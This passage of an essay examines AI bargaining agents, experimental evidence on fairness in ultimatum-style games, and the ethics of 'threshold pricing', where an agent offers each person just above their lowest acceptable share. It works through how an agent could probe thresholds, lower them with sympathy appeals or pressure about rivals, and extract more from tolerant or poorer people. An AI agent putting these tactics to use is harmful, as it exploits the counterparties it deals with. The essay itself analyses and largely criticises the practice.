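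The third group faced the same model and almost the same offers, but refused only 3 times instead of 18. After the game, each student had a 50% chance of being paid for their own points. Otherwise, they were paid for the points that an AI agent in the same role had earned against another participant. A student who refused an offer might therefore cost a fellow student money. Refusing also cost the student less on average, because their own points counted only half the time, so self-interest can't explain why refusals fell.

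The instructions did not say explicitly that a student's decisions could affect someone else's pay, because that might have hinted at how to behave. Afterwards, 24 of the 26 students said they had known this. Fifteen said it had not influenced them much. That is hard to reconcile with the size of the effect, but people don't always know why they accepted an offer.

This result matters because agents in real markets always bargain for somebody, unlike the students' opponent whose points went to nobody. A shopper who refuses Nibble's price, for example, may cost a mattress company a sale. If people are reluctant to hurt the person or business an agent represents, the agent could win better terms by reminding them whom it represents. FishBargain already does something similar for ordinary sellers when it complains to win a buyer's sympathy.

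The same reluctance might not protect a large company. The student who stood to gain in Osaka had no part in making the offer, so refusing it would have hurt an innocent person. Walmart, however, decides what its agent may offer and profits when a supplier accepts too little. A supplier who holds Walmart responsible could see refusal as fair punishment, so knowing that Walmart benefits might make her less willing to accept. An experiment with a company as the principal could settle this, but Fu and colleagues did not run one.

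The sample is also small. Each group had 26 students, who each responded to about five opening offers, so a few stubborn people in one group could account for most of the 15 extra refusals. The effect remains statistically significant when the researchers allow for repeated answers from the same person, but the evidence is weaker than a simple count of offers suggests. The participants were young, and 86% regularly used ChatGPT. Their behaviour over a few thousand yen can't show how a cheese maker would respond if her largest customer's agent made a poor offer.

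As proposers, the students were not more generous when they knew that a person would benefit. They offered GPT-5.4 an average of 38.3 points, compared with 38.2 when they didn't know this. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) found much the same in a far larger experiment, with 2,234 people in the United States. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left out the third. The screen labelled some players as AI, although people made every decision, so any difference in treatment came from the label, not from how an AI played.

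Players labelled human who faced one opponent with each label opened by offering 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. In groups that mixed the two labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. The gap was 16.0 pence a round when the instructions described the AI as acting independently, and 14.8 pence when they described it as acting for a human. Godazgar and colleagues found little sign that having a human behind the AI helped, though they could not quite rule out a modest benefit. Someone who sends an AI agent to a car dealer may therefore get a worse opening offer than they would in person, even if the dealer knows the agent is buying for a person.

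### Why other experiments disagree

Several experiments have found more resistance to AI than Fu and colleagues did. Fu and colleagues describe a repeated ultimatum game, run by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025), in which people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a human, but refused advantageous ones less often. According to Niszczota and Antoniou, these participants also reported more negative emotions after unfair AI offers. The Osaka students, by contrast, reported less anger. Niszczota and Antoniou also describe an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues (2025) in which responders raised the minimum they would accept when a language model made the offer.

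Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents about the same in a one-shot ultimatum game. But people were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person, which fits the Osaka result.

*For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) reports the strongest resistance, in an experiment with 480 people. Responders could choose to bargain with a human, a human using an AI decision aid, or an AI system acting for a human who took no part. Most chose a human, and responders demanded more money to make a deal with the AI system. The great majority of those who expected to earn most by choosing the AI system still avoided it.

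The type of game explains only part of this. Borthakur and colleagues and the Osaka team both had people play repeatedly, yet their results differ. In the Osaka game, responders who refused the opening offer could make a counteroffer. A refusal in the ultimatum game is final, so it is a better way to punish. That could explain why people punished the AI more in Borthakur and colleagues' ultimatum game, but not why Ozkes and colleagues found so little difference in theirs.

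The amount of money at stake is a weaker explanation for the conflict. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that larger sums make people somewhat less likely to refuse offers from other people. But within each experiment, people played for similar sums against humans and machines, so stakes could explain the conflict only if larger sums changed how people treat AI more than how they treat humans. To test this, researchers would have to vary both the sum and the opponent in the same experiment.

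Who receives the AI's earnings also does little to explain the results. In Osaka, people became more accepting when the money could go to a person, but in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, the AI was already acting for a person and responders still demanded more from it. It may matter more that Erlei and colleagues let responders choose a human opponent instead. Responders who disliked bargaining with software could avoid it, while the Osaka students could only show their dislike by refusing offers and losing money.

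The size of the offers probably matters too. Nearly every AI offer in Osaka was 40, which is close to equal, and people may treat humans and machines differently only when an offer is low enough to offend them. Familiarity with AI may also matter. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues predates ChatGPT, which most of the Osaka students used regularly. The students who used it most accepted more opening offers, but this result combines students who faced the AI with students who faced each other, so it doesn't show that familiarity made anyone more tolerant of AI in particular.

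### What people consider appropriate

People's decisions in these games depend on both their wish for money and their beliefs about how one ought to behave. Niszczota and Antoniou studied the beliefs separately by describing possible decisions to people and asking how socially appropriate each one was. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what they thought most people believed.

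The first experiment, with 1,153 people in the UK, used the dictator game, in which one player divides £10 and the other has no say. Some participants judged splits made by a person, and others judged the same splits made by a language model acting for a person. Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate. But participants who judged the model gave lower ratings to every split that left the recipient with £0 to £7, and the difference was largest at £4. Even an equal split scored about 0.2 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the model made it. So participants must have disapproved partly of handing the decision to software at all.

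In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States judged refusals in the ultimatum game. They thought it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a language model than the same offer from a person. So people may consider a low offer worse when it comes from an AI without thinking it justifies a harsher response. This is broadly consistent with the overall acceptance rates in Osaka, but not with the extra refusals that Borthakur and colleagues observed.

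Participants considered it more appropriate to refuse an offer of more than half when it came from a language model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such an offer seems unfair to the person the model represents, who keeps only two-tenths of the money if the model gives away eight-tenths. But Borthakur and colleagues found that participants actually refused advantageous offers from an AI less often. Both findings can be true, because people may believe that they should turn down a windfall from someone else's agent and still take it.

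The participants had no general objection to a language model refusing an offer on someone's behalf, and judged it about as appropriate as a person refusing it. Most people would therefore accept a consumer's agent that refuses an unfair price.

### When people cannot see the gains

In a market, where people usually can't see the gains, an AI's offer can also change what they consider a fair price. Shen and Jin (2024), in *Bargaining with algorithms*, ran five studies of bargaining between businesses, between private individuals, and between businesses and consumers. People adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm proposed the price than when a person did. They believed the algorithm was precise and knew the market well.

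This can cost people money even if their acceptance thresholds stay the same. A shopper who assumes that an AI's price reflects careful market analysis could misjudge how much each side gains, like the bicycle buyer who was wrong about the seller's limit. She might refuse an obviously unequal split in a laboratory but accept one in a shop because she doesn't recognise that it's unequal.

How much this matters may depend on the kind of bargaining. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people playing retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language models playing suppliers. Under most conditions, the results resembled those of negotiations between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and both sides could exchange only structured offers, the language models got higher prices and a larger share of the gains.

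Shen and Jin found that trust in the algorithm's accuracy affected people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds more strongly. An agent that made everyone the same confident offer could therefore take more from the people who can least afford to overpay, without collecting any data about them. Casting doubt on the AI's infallibility reduced the effect, but a seller who benefits from that trust has little reason to do so.

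## How an agent can profit from a person's acceptance threshold

An agent that makes everyone the same offer loses money on people who refuse and on people who would have accepted less. With threshold pricing, the agent avoids both losses by estimating each person's acceptance threshold and offering just above it.

### The best single offer

Before the agent knows anything about a particular person, it can use past deals to estimate how likely people are to accept each offer. For each one, it multiplies that chance by the amount it would keep, then picks the offer with the highest result. A lower offer leaves the agent with more if the person accepts, but makes acceptance less likely.

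The chance of acceptance depends on how strongly people dislike unequal shares. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, put this dislike into a formula that economists still use. Someone who gets x while the other side gets y values the outcome at:

- x − a × (y − x) if the other side gets more
- x − b × (x − y) if the other side gets less

The envy weight, a, measures how much the person minds being behind, and b measures how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so b is never larger than a.

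Suppose an agent and a person are dividing a total of 1, and the agent offers the person a share s that is less than half. The agent would keep 1 − s, which is 1 − 2s more than the person gets. If the person refuses, both get nothing, which the formula values at zero. The person therefore accepts if s − a(1 − 2s) is at least zero, where a is their envy weight, so s must be at least a/(1 + 2a). This threshold is zero for someone with an envy weight of 0 and a third for someone with a weight of 1. It stays below a half however large a is, so everyone in this model accepts an equal split.

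Fehr and Schmidt chose four envy weights, and a share of the population for each, to match the results of ultimatum games. The table applies these weights and shares to a sum of 100. In each row, the last two columns show what happens if the agent offers everyone that row's amount.

| Envy weight | Share of people | Smallest amount they accept | People who accept this offer | Agent's average earnings |
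|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% | 30.0 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25 | 60% | 45.0 |
| 1 | 30% | 33.3 | 90% | 60.0 |
| 4 | 10% | 44.4 | 100% | 55.6 |

The best single offer is 33.3. With that offer, the agent earns 60 on average and the people it bargains with earn 30, counting those who refuse and get nothing. In the bicycle sale, where the gains are $40, the seller's agent would ask for $86.67.

If this agent raised its offer to 44.4, everyone would accept and it would earn only 4.4 less. Many human proposers would offer even more because, unlike an agent built only to maximise earnings, they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 40% of people dislike it so much that they would offer half even to someone they knew would take less.

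### When the agent knows each person's limit

Now suppose the agent knows everyone's threshold and offers exactly that amount, perhaps with a penny added to settle the matter.

| Smallest amount the person accepts | Receives when everyone is offered 33.3 | Receives under threshold pricing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 0 | −33.3 |
| 25 | 33.3 | 25 | −8.3 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 44.4 | 0 (refuses) | 44.4 | +44.4 |
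| Average | 30.0 | 21.9 | −8.1 |

Everyone now accepts, and the agent's average earnings rise from 60 to 78.1. Only 5.6 of that increase comes from deals that would otherwise have failed. The other 12.5 comes from paying less to people who would have accepted 33.3.

Most people still receive some money, but according to the model, nobody is better off than if they had refused. A person who gets 44.4 resents the agent's larger share just enough to cancel the benefit of the money. When everyone was offered 33.3, the two least envious groups came out ahead by 33.3 and 16.7.

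People who would accept any offer lose the most, the whole 33.3, while the most demanding people gain. The agent's principal might therefore hear few objections from the people who lose most. They may still care about fairness. In a real market, a person may accept a low offer because they need the money or dislike arguing, and the agent would see only that they accepted.

The exact figures are illustrative. Fehr and Schmidt call their own test of these numbers across different games "rather crude", and their formula doesn't account for the proposer's intentions separately from the shares. Someone who learned that an agent had tailored a low offer to them might refuse an amount they would otherwise accept. But whatever the percentages, anyone whose threshold is below the single offer loses when the agent discovers that threshold.

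### Learning from replies

The agent could start by offering a new supplier 33.3. If she refuses, she must belong to the most demanding group, and the agent should offer her 44.4 next time. If she accepts, she is equally likely to belong to each of the other three groups.

The agent has to risk a refusal to find out whether she would take less. Repeating the offer of 33.3 would earn it 66.7 for certain. An offer of 25 has a two-thirds chance of success and would earn 50 on average, which is 16.7 less. If she accepts, the agent can keep offering her 25 and earn 8.3 more in each later deal. Given the two-thirds chance that she accepts, the average gain is 5.6 per later deal, so the test raises the agent's expected earnings only if more than three later deals follow.

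An agent risks less when it tests a person's threshold in ordinary haggling, because a refusal rarely ends the talks. The agent can start low and raise its offer until the person accepts. But a person who realises that refusing leads to better offers has a reason to refuse amounts she would otherwise take. The agent would then overestimate her threshold, which benefits her.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that learn in this way. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. One type of agent proposed the trade with the highest gain multiplied by the chance of acceptance, then ruled out any valuations that the other players' replies contradicted. Groups of these agents achieved 74% to 80% of the greatest possible total gains. In the version with three colours,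 groups of people achieved 59%. The agents' self-interested proposals often failed, but the gains from the successful ones more than compensated.

Those agents played only each other, and they assumed that a player would accept any trade that made money. People break that assumption when they refuse an unfair offer. The bicycle buyer who insists on a quarter of the gains refuses to pay $93, so such an agent would wrongly conclude that the bicycle is worth less than $93 to her. This mistake would still lead the agent towards $90, the highest price she will pay. An agent can therefore profit from a person's sense of fairness without knowing that fairness is why the person refused.

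In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Google DeepMind tested an agent that updated its model of the other player after each move. The agent played *Deal or No Deal*, in which two players divide books, hats and basketballs without knowing how much the other values each item. Measured by the two sides' combined results, the training method could produce agents that did about as well with people as people did with each other, so modeling an opponent didn't have to come at the opponent's expense.

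Language models are worse at inferring another party's position from the conversation alone. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), simulated negotiators identified their partner's top priority 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their estimates of the partner's reservation value were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. They were almost as confident when they got the top priority wrong as when they got it right. If estimates of fairness thresholds were equally inaccurate, an agent could not reliably distinguish someone who would accept 25 from someone who insisted on 44.

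An agent might do better with information from outside the conversation. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses language models to model how individuals decide in a range of psychological tasks, including dividing money with a stranger and stating the smallest amount they would accept in an ultimatum game. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) also includes a question about the smallest share of $100 a person would accept. If such models could predict a person's threshold from their other choices, an agent wouldn't need a test offer. Outside the laboratory, though, few people state their threshold in advance, so a company would have to infer it from purchases, complaints or past negotiations.

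People may also give their limit away. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on behalf of consumers, includes a simulated opponent that exploits this. If the consumer's agent reveals its reservation price, the opponent offers exactly that price and doesn't move. If the agent reveals a deadline, a lack of alternatives or eagerness to deal, the opponent limits its concessions. The benchmark can replay the same negotiation without the revealing sentence to calculate how much the disclosure cost the consumer.

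### Fair offers, threshold pricing and lowering the limit

An agent can take a person's sense of fairness into account without using it against them. GPT-5.4's near-equal offers in Osaka seemed aimed at quick acceptance, but nobody got less for being willing to accept less. A company could likewise instruct its agent to offer everyone a share that most people consider fair.

A seller's agent that sincerely tries to leave the buyer a share of the item's value can still fail to make a deal if the two sides disagree about what the item is worth. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) describes this problem when both sides use agents. Suppose the seller's agent promises to leave the buyer 30% of the item's value, which it estimates at $100, so it asks for $70. The buyer's agent also requires 30% but estimates the value at $90, so it will pay no more than $63. They don't reach a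 deal, even though both apply the same rule.

In threshold pricing, the agent finds out the lowest offer each person will accept, so more tolerant people get less. The more the agent knows about these thresholds, the more it gives up by being generous, so self-interest encourages near-equal offers mainly when the agent knows little. In the example, the agent gives up only 4.4 by offering everyone 44.4 when it can't tell people apart, but 22.5 when it knows every threshold.

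An agent can also try to lower the threshold itself. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, reducing a person's envy weight from 1 to 0.5 would lower their threshold from 33.3 to 25. An appeal for sympathy might do this by making the person less bothered by the other side's larger share. Telling people who benefits could work the same way, since the Osaka students accepted 97.6% of low opening offers when another participant could be paid for the model's points.

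Urgency can work by making people believe they have rivals. A person who refuses a poor offer normally prevents an unequal deal, but if someone else will accept the offer, refusing doesn't prevent the deal. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière (1997) in which several responders competed for one proposer's offer. By the fifth and final round, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15% of the amount being divided. FishBargain's warning that an item may sell out could have a similar effect on a buyer who believes it, although the responders in the experiment had real rivals.

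The evidence that AI agents can lower people's limits is mixed. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an AI's attempts at relational talk (conversation meant to build rapport) backfire in commercial settings. Time pressure can also backfire, as it did with inexperienced responders in the ultimatum game. Godazgar and colleagues found that mentioning who benefits barely changed what people offered an AI-labelled opponent, though people may respond differently when deciding whether to accept an offer.

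Some offers may be too low for any of these cues to make people accept them. In *Evaluating Social Engineering Risks in AI-based Interaction using Biometrics* (2026), people played games against a language model in a test of whether it could manipulate them. They refused every offer that gave them 10% and accepted all but one of the less extreme offers. The reported percentages are consistent with a group of only 11 people, so this is weak evidence at best.

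### What personalised prices do to customers

The best evidence on whether a company could profit from individual customers' limits comes from personalised prices, which a seller sets for one person using data about them. Personalised pricing doesn't require bargaining, and the seller estimates the most a customer will pay without asking why they won't pay more. But that limit already reflects any objection the customer has to paying an unfair price.

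*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) describes two experiments with ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service whose customers were businesses looking for staff. In the first, ZipRecruiter quoted new customers randomly chosen monthly prices. The researchers used the responses to estimate how customers' sensitivity to price varied with details they gave at registration, such as location, job type and the benefits they offered.

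ZipRecruiter had been charging everyone $99. Dubé and Misra calculated that the most profitable single price was $327, and that personalised prices would raise expected profit by another 19%. Under personalised prices, 63% of customers would pay less than $327. But total consumer surplus, the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they do pay, would fall by 25% (Xie gives 23%), because the customers who paid more would lose more than the majority gained.

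The second experiment tested these estimates on new customers. Personalised prices earned $41.59 per potential customer, compared with $37.79 for a single price of $249. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069). ZipRecruiter had capped the personalised prices at $499, partly because it worried that higher ones would create ill will. The cap made a large difference to customers. Dubé and Misra estimate that, compared with charging everyone $327, capped personalised prices would reduce consumer surplus by only 2% and raise profit by 8%.

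A study of ride-hailing found a similar division between winners and losers. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* reports estimates that personalised prices would raise the platform's profit by about 8% and reduce consumer surplus by 2% to 3%, but leave 62.5% of riders better off. Riders who cared less about price and more about a short wait would be worse off.

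Most customers gain in these studies, but in the Fehr and Schmidt example only the most demanding 10% receive more money. One reason for the difference is that a high single price drives many customers away. Only about 15% of ZipRecruiter's potential customers signed up at $249, so the company could win many more by charging some of them less. In the Fehr and Schmidt example, 90% of people already accept the single offer, and the agent gains mainly by paying them less.

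At ZipRecruiter, larger firms tended to pay more and smaller ones less, which many people would consider a reasonable way to share the cost. An agent that adjusts its offers to people's tolerance for unfairness has no such tendency, and could charge a small firm more than a large one if the small firm's owner was less likely to object.

Errors in a seller's estimates also protect customers. Dubé and Misra point out that their prices were far from perfect price discrimination, in which the seller knows every customer's limit and takes all the surplus. An agent with better estimates would come closer to that. But in some of their simulations, customers were worse off overall when the seller could not use certain kinds of data.

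### What happens when customers notice

A company that profits from threshold pricing may lose later sales if people discover the practice. In *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, Anderson and Simester (2010) followed more than 50,000 customers of a retailer for 28 months to see how people reacted when the retailer cut the price of something they had already bought. Among customers who had paid full price, those who received a catalogue with deep discounts placed nearly 15% fewer orders than those whose catalogue had shallow ones. According to Time, 34% of the deep-discount group never ordered again, compared with 27% of the other group.

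The retailer's best customers reacted most strongly, and revenue from them fell by an average of more than $90 each. Overall, the retailer lost about $155,000 in profit. These customers were reacting to a later price cut, not to a lower price for somebody else, so the experiment tests personalised offers only indirectly. *Behavioral Constraints on Pricing*, a laboratory study, tests them more directly. Customers were less likely to buy when the seller charged them more than another customer, and more likely when it charged them less.

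Both reactions require people to know about the other price. ZipRecruiter showed its price only after a business had registered, so Dubé and Misra expected that most customers would never learn that prices varied. Other people's prices are even harder to see when an agent bargains in a private chat. The mattress shoppers who compared Nibble's prices online could see that some people had paid less, but a cheese maker has no easy way to find out what the grocer's agent offered her competitors.

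In Xie's theoretical model, the seller also has to weigh today's gain against future deals, because an offer above what the buyer's agent may accept damages the relationship and makes later deals less likely, even if the agent refuses it. Xie finds that sellers have more reason to respect the buyer's limit when they expect more future business and the buyer can recognise who made earlier offers. Threshold pricing would therefore be most tempting with one-off customers, such as someone buying a mattress or seeking a refund.

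### Whether companies already do this

There is no public evidence that any deployed AI agent estimates individual people's acceptance thresholds and offers just above them. Dubé and Misra wrote in 2022 that nobody knew how widely companies used personalised prices of any kind. ZipRecruiter chose to charge everyone $249 after the first experiment, and was still doing so in November 2020.

Some bargaining systems adapt to the other side. *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), describes a procurement system called Nego Wiz that compares the current negotiation with a partner's past behaviour and then chooses a cooperative, competitive or neutral persona. The persona determines how the system makes concessions. The description does not cover fairness limits. FishBargain also adjusts to the buyer's latest offer, but its prices are partly random.

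Pactum may have enough data from past negotiations to estimate what different suppliers will tolerate, but nothing it has published shows that it does so. Outsiders would struggle to tell, because in any single conversation threshold pricing looks like ordinary haggling.

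## Whether it is wrong to use a person's sense of fairness against them

Threshold pricing may be unacceptable even though an agent could practise it without lying, and everyone who accepted its offers would be better off financially than if they had walked away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and allows that this can happen in a deal that benefits both sides. If a hiker is lost in the desert without water, a passer-by who sells her a bottle for $1,000 may save her life and still exploit her.

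The case against threshold pricing fits into a short argument:

1. The agent knows the lowest offer that a person will accept.
2. It uses that knowledge to take nearly all the gains from trade.
3. Taking unfair advantage of someone is wrong, even when both sides consent and benefit.
4. Threshold pricing is therefore wrong.

The conclusion doesn't follow from premises 1 and 2. A chess player who takes advantage of a weakness in an opponent's defence isn't being unfair, and the premises don't show that the agent is different. The argument needs a further premise that states a standard of fairness that threshold pricing violates. The existing premises also need some revision.

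### What the agent knows and takes

Premise 1 is too strong. Language models are poor at guessing other people's limits from conversation, and nobody has shown that a deployed agent estimates acceptance thresholds at all. But an agent that acts on a rough estimate can still take unfair advantage of someone whenever the estimate is close.

It is also unclear whether software knows or believes anything in the sense that blame requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson holds that one person exploits another only if they gain unfairly and believe, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other person. "Ought to believe" covers negligence. For example, a company might tell its agent only to maximise earnings, and the agent might learn to offer less to tolerant people without anyone intending it. The company could discover this by comparing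 the agent's offers, so it has no excuse for not knowing.

If Premise 2 refers to money, it is false for many people. If the bicycle buyer insists on a quarter of the gains, she keeps $10 of the $40 even when the seller's agent knows her threshold exactly. A buyer who would accept anything keeps a cent. Both get the least they will accept, so the premise should say that the agent leaves people with no more than that minimum.

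A buyer's sense of fairness protects her, because without it she would get almost nothing. The agent uses it against her by finding the worst deal she will still accept, so people who tolerate more unfairness get worse deals.

Charging a buyer more because she has a low acceptance threshold is harder to defend than the long-standing practice of charging more to people who want something more. A high reservation price reflects how much the bicycle is worth to the buyer, so someone who pays more at least gets more out of it. A low acceptance threshold has nothing to do with the bicycle's value or the cost of selling it. The buyer may have a low threshold because she is generous, short of money or unwilling to argue, and none of these is an obvious reason to charge her more.

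Most people object strongly when a seller uses what it has learned about one person to raise the price. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) telephoned residents of Toronto and Vancouver and asked them to judge business decisions. In one, a landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job very close to the house and is unlikely to move, so he raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. Of the 157 people asked, 91% called this unfair. In another, an employer asks four equally qualified applicants for the lowest salary they would accept and hires whoever names the lowest; 64% thought this unfair.

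The landlord takes advantage of the tenant's weak outside option, not her tolerance of unfairness, so his conduct isn't quite threshold pricing. Kahneman and colleagues also meant only to describe public opinion, and a majority can be wrong about ethics. Their results are better evidence of what customers would resent than of what is wrong.

### Better off than with no deal

One objection to premise 3 is what philosophers call the non-worseness claim. It holds that dealing with someone cannot be worse than not dealing with them if one has a right not to deal, both sides consent and benefit, and the deal harms nobody else. For example, a shop is free not to sell someone a mattress. On this view, selling her one at a price that leaves her slightly better off cannot be worse than selling her nothing.

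Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, points out that the philosopher Alan Wertheimer formulated the non-worseness claim but rejected it. Its best-known defender, Matt Zwolinski, argues in *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008) that people are largely mistaken to condemn sellers who charge very high prices in an emergency. Zwolinski (2009) adds that the claim supports the view that price gouging is permissible, even if it doesn't show that the sellers are virtuous.

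The claim compares a bad deal with no deal and leaves out the fair deal the seller could have made. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a shop that could sell a snow shovel for an exorbitant $30, sell it for the normal $15, or not sell it. A customer who pays $30 is better off than without a shovel, but $15 worse off than if the shop had charged the normal price.

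A defender of the non-worseness claim can answer that the shop still did more for her than anyone who sold her nothing. Faraci thinks this misses the point, because the complaint was about unfairness, not whether she benefited. The claim already requires both sides to consent. If coercing someone into a beneficial deal can be wrong, benefit isn't all that matters, and defenders need a reason to count consent but not fairness.

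Zwolinski also asks why helping someone a little should create a duty to help them more, when people who don't help at all have no such duty. That is a good question when helping requires a sacrifice, but a company that bargains for profit isn't making a sacrifice. It would still gain at a fair price, so the duty costs it only the extra profit it would make by charging an unfair price.

Consent may be a better defence than benefit. In *Exploitation's grounding problem*, Ferguson (2024) argues that valid consent makes an unfair deal permissible. He had an old smartwatch worth about $75 on eBay, and he considered selling it to a neighbour for $20 before deciding to give it to her. If he may give the watch away, he argues, he may also agree to sell it for too little, even when he is only trying to get the best price he can. On this view, a shopper who agrees to an unfair price gives up her claim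 to a fair one.

But Ferguson knew what the watch was worth. A shopper usually can't see how low an agent would have gone, or tell that the agent based its offer on her tolerance. Ignorance alone doesn't invalidate her consent, since sellers often know more than buyers. According to Ferguson, consent fails when one side deceives the other, when pressure interferes with a person's thinking, or when one side threatens to do something it has no right to do. A company therefore has a good defence if its customers understand how the agent sets prices, have time to think and can easily go elsewhere, but a much weaker one if the agent profits from people who are confused, exhausted or dependent on the company.

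Even if threshold pricing is wrong, other people may have reason not to stop it. Faraci argues that an employer who pays a worker unfairly little acts wrongly even if the worker has no better option, but that outsiders shouldn't do anything whose only effect would be that the worker loses his job. A ban on threshold pricing would be less likely to backfire like this, because an agent that made everyone the same offer would still profit and so have good reason to keep dealing. The ban would mainly hurt the most demanding people, who would refuse that offer.

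### How an agent differs from a human negotiator

Car salespeople size up their customers and hold out for more from those who seem reluctant to argue. The fact that this is common doesn't make it acceptable. Kahneman and colleagues note that people can come to regard terms as normal even if they first thought them unfair. Even if the practice is acceptable for salespeople, it might not be for an agent, which has more data, can bargain for longer, and deals with far more people.

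*Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent gains by learning to read one person's face. Each of 66 people bargained twice with a humanoid robot that watched their face. The robot was more likely to hold its position when the person showed signs of pleasure, and more likely to concede when they showed signs of displeasure. In one session it used a general model of facial expressions, and in the other a model that kept learning from that person's face.

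With the personalised model, the share of people's moves that were concessions rose from 28.1% to 37.4%. The robot's average score rose only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.75 out of 1, and a further analysis didn't show that the extra concessions caused the gain. People's own scores didn't change significantly, and they rated the personalised robot as more attentive to their feelings. Good human negotiators read faces too, so the difference between them and the robot looks like a modest one of degree.

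Patience matters more in a long exchange. A salesperson who haggles for an hour also loses an hour, so both sides have a reason to settle. An agent loses almost nothing by continuing, so it can wait for the customer to tire.

A customer who dislikes one pushy salesperson can try another dealer with different habits. But if most companies used agents that found the worst terms each person would accept, tolerant people would get poor terms wherever they went. In the chip-trading experiment by Qian and colleagues, people consistently proposed fair trades without any explicit incentive to do so. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that repeated dealings with highly extractive agents could undermine such norms and make bargaining more adversarial. If that happened, people who had never dealt with such an agent would also suffer. The non-worseness claim would then no longer apply, because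 it covers only deals that harm nobody else.

In a single bargain, the agent does much the same thing as a skilled salesperson, perhaps a little better. Across a whole market, the difference could become one of kind, because people who tolerate unfair offers would no longer be protected by sellers not knowing who they are. A company also has more control over an agent than over a salesperson's hunches, because it can read the agent's instructions, check its offers and change how it behaves. That control makes the company more responsible for the result.

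### Loyalty and lower prices for poorer buyers

A principal might object that its agent owes loyalty to the principal and not to the person on the other side. An agent that gives away its principal's money to be nice is failing at its job. But loyalty can't permit an agent to do what its principal may not do, so it is a reason to seek the best deal only among the acceptable ones. If it would be wrong for a shop owner to profit from a customer's tolerance in person, it is also wrong for the owner to have software do it.

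Treating people fairly may also cost the principal less than it expects. In Kahneman and colleagues' survey, 68% of people said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. Some of them probably wouldn't switch in practice, but a shop could lose a lot of business even if only half of them did.

The same limit on loyalty applies to an agent that works for a consumer. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that a shop can exploit a customer much richer than its owner, because exploitation depends on the terms of the deal, not on who has more money. By that reasoning, a car buyer's agent could exploit a dealer.

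Personalised prices can help people who couldn't afford a uniform price. At ZipRecruiter, for example, smaller firms tended to get the lower prices. Zwolinski similarly argues that critics of price gouging have to compare it with realistic alternatives, which he thinks would be less just.

But ability to pay is different from tolerance for unfairness. Someone who is short of money may be unable to hold out for better terms, and threshold pricing would then charge her more because she is poor. A company can give discounts based on income or firm size without penalising people who readily accept bad offers, but it would have to specify which facts about a customer may affect the price. An agent that learns only from acceptances and refusals can't distinguish a customer who can't afford an offer from one who finds it insulting.

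### Five standards of a fair price

The argument against threshold pricing still needs a standard of fairness. Philosophers and economists have suggested several, which differ greatly in what an agent must know to apply them.

| Standard | What the agent must know |
|---|---|
| Equal split of the gains | Both sides' reservation prices |
| Competitive market price | What the item would cost if both sides were well informed and had plenty of alternatives |
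| Customary reference price | The usual price, and whether the seller's costs have changed |
| Equal treatment of like customers | What it offers other people, and which differences between them justify a different price |
| Publicity | How people would react to a true account of how it sets prices |

Splitting the gains equally gives a price of $80 in the bicycle sale, but this standard fails when one side has much more at stake. If the lost hiker values her life at $1 million and pays $1,000 for water, she gets 99.9% of the gains. By this standard she is exploiting the seller, which can't be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few current theories of exploitation rely on equality, partly because of cases like this.

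An equal split also takes each side's outside option as given. Suppose a thief burgles a traveller's hotel room and she has to sell her phone at once. With more time she might get $1,000 for it, but now she would take $100, and the only buyer will pay up to $200. An equal split gives her $150, regardless of why she is desperate. So does the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. To apply either, the agent would have to discover the lowest price she would accept, which would also help it take advantage of her.

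Wertheimer proposed that a fair price is what an item would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. John Locke had reached a similar view in the 17th century. He thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a well-supplied one, because the higher price was the market price there. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. Threshold pricing is more like the anchor sale, because it depends on one buyer's weakness.

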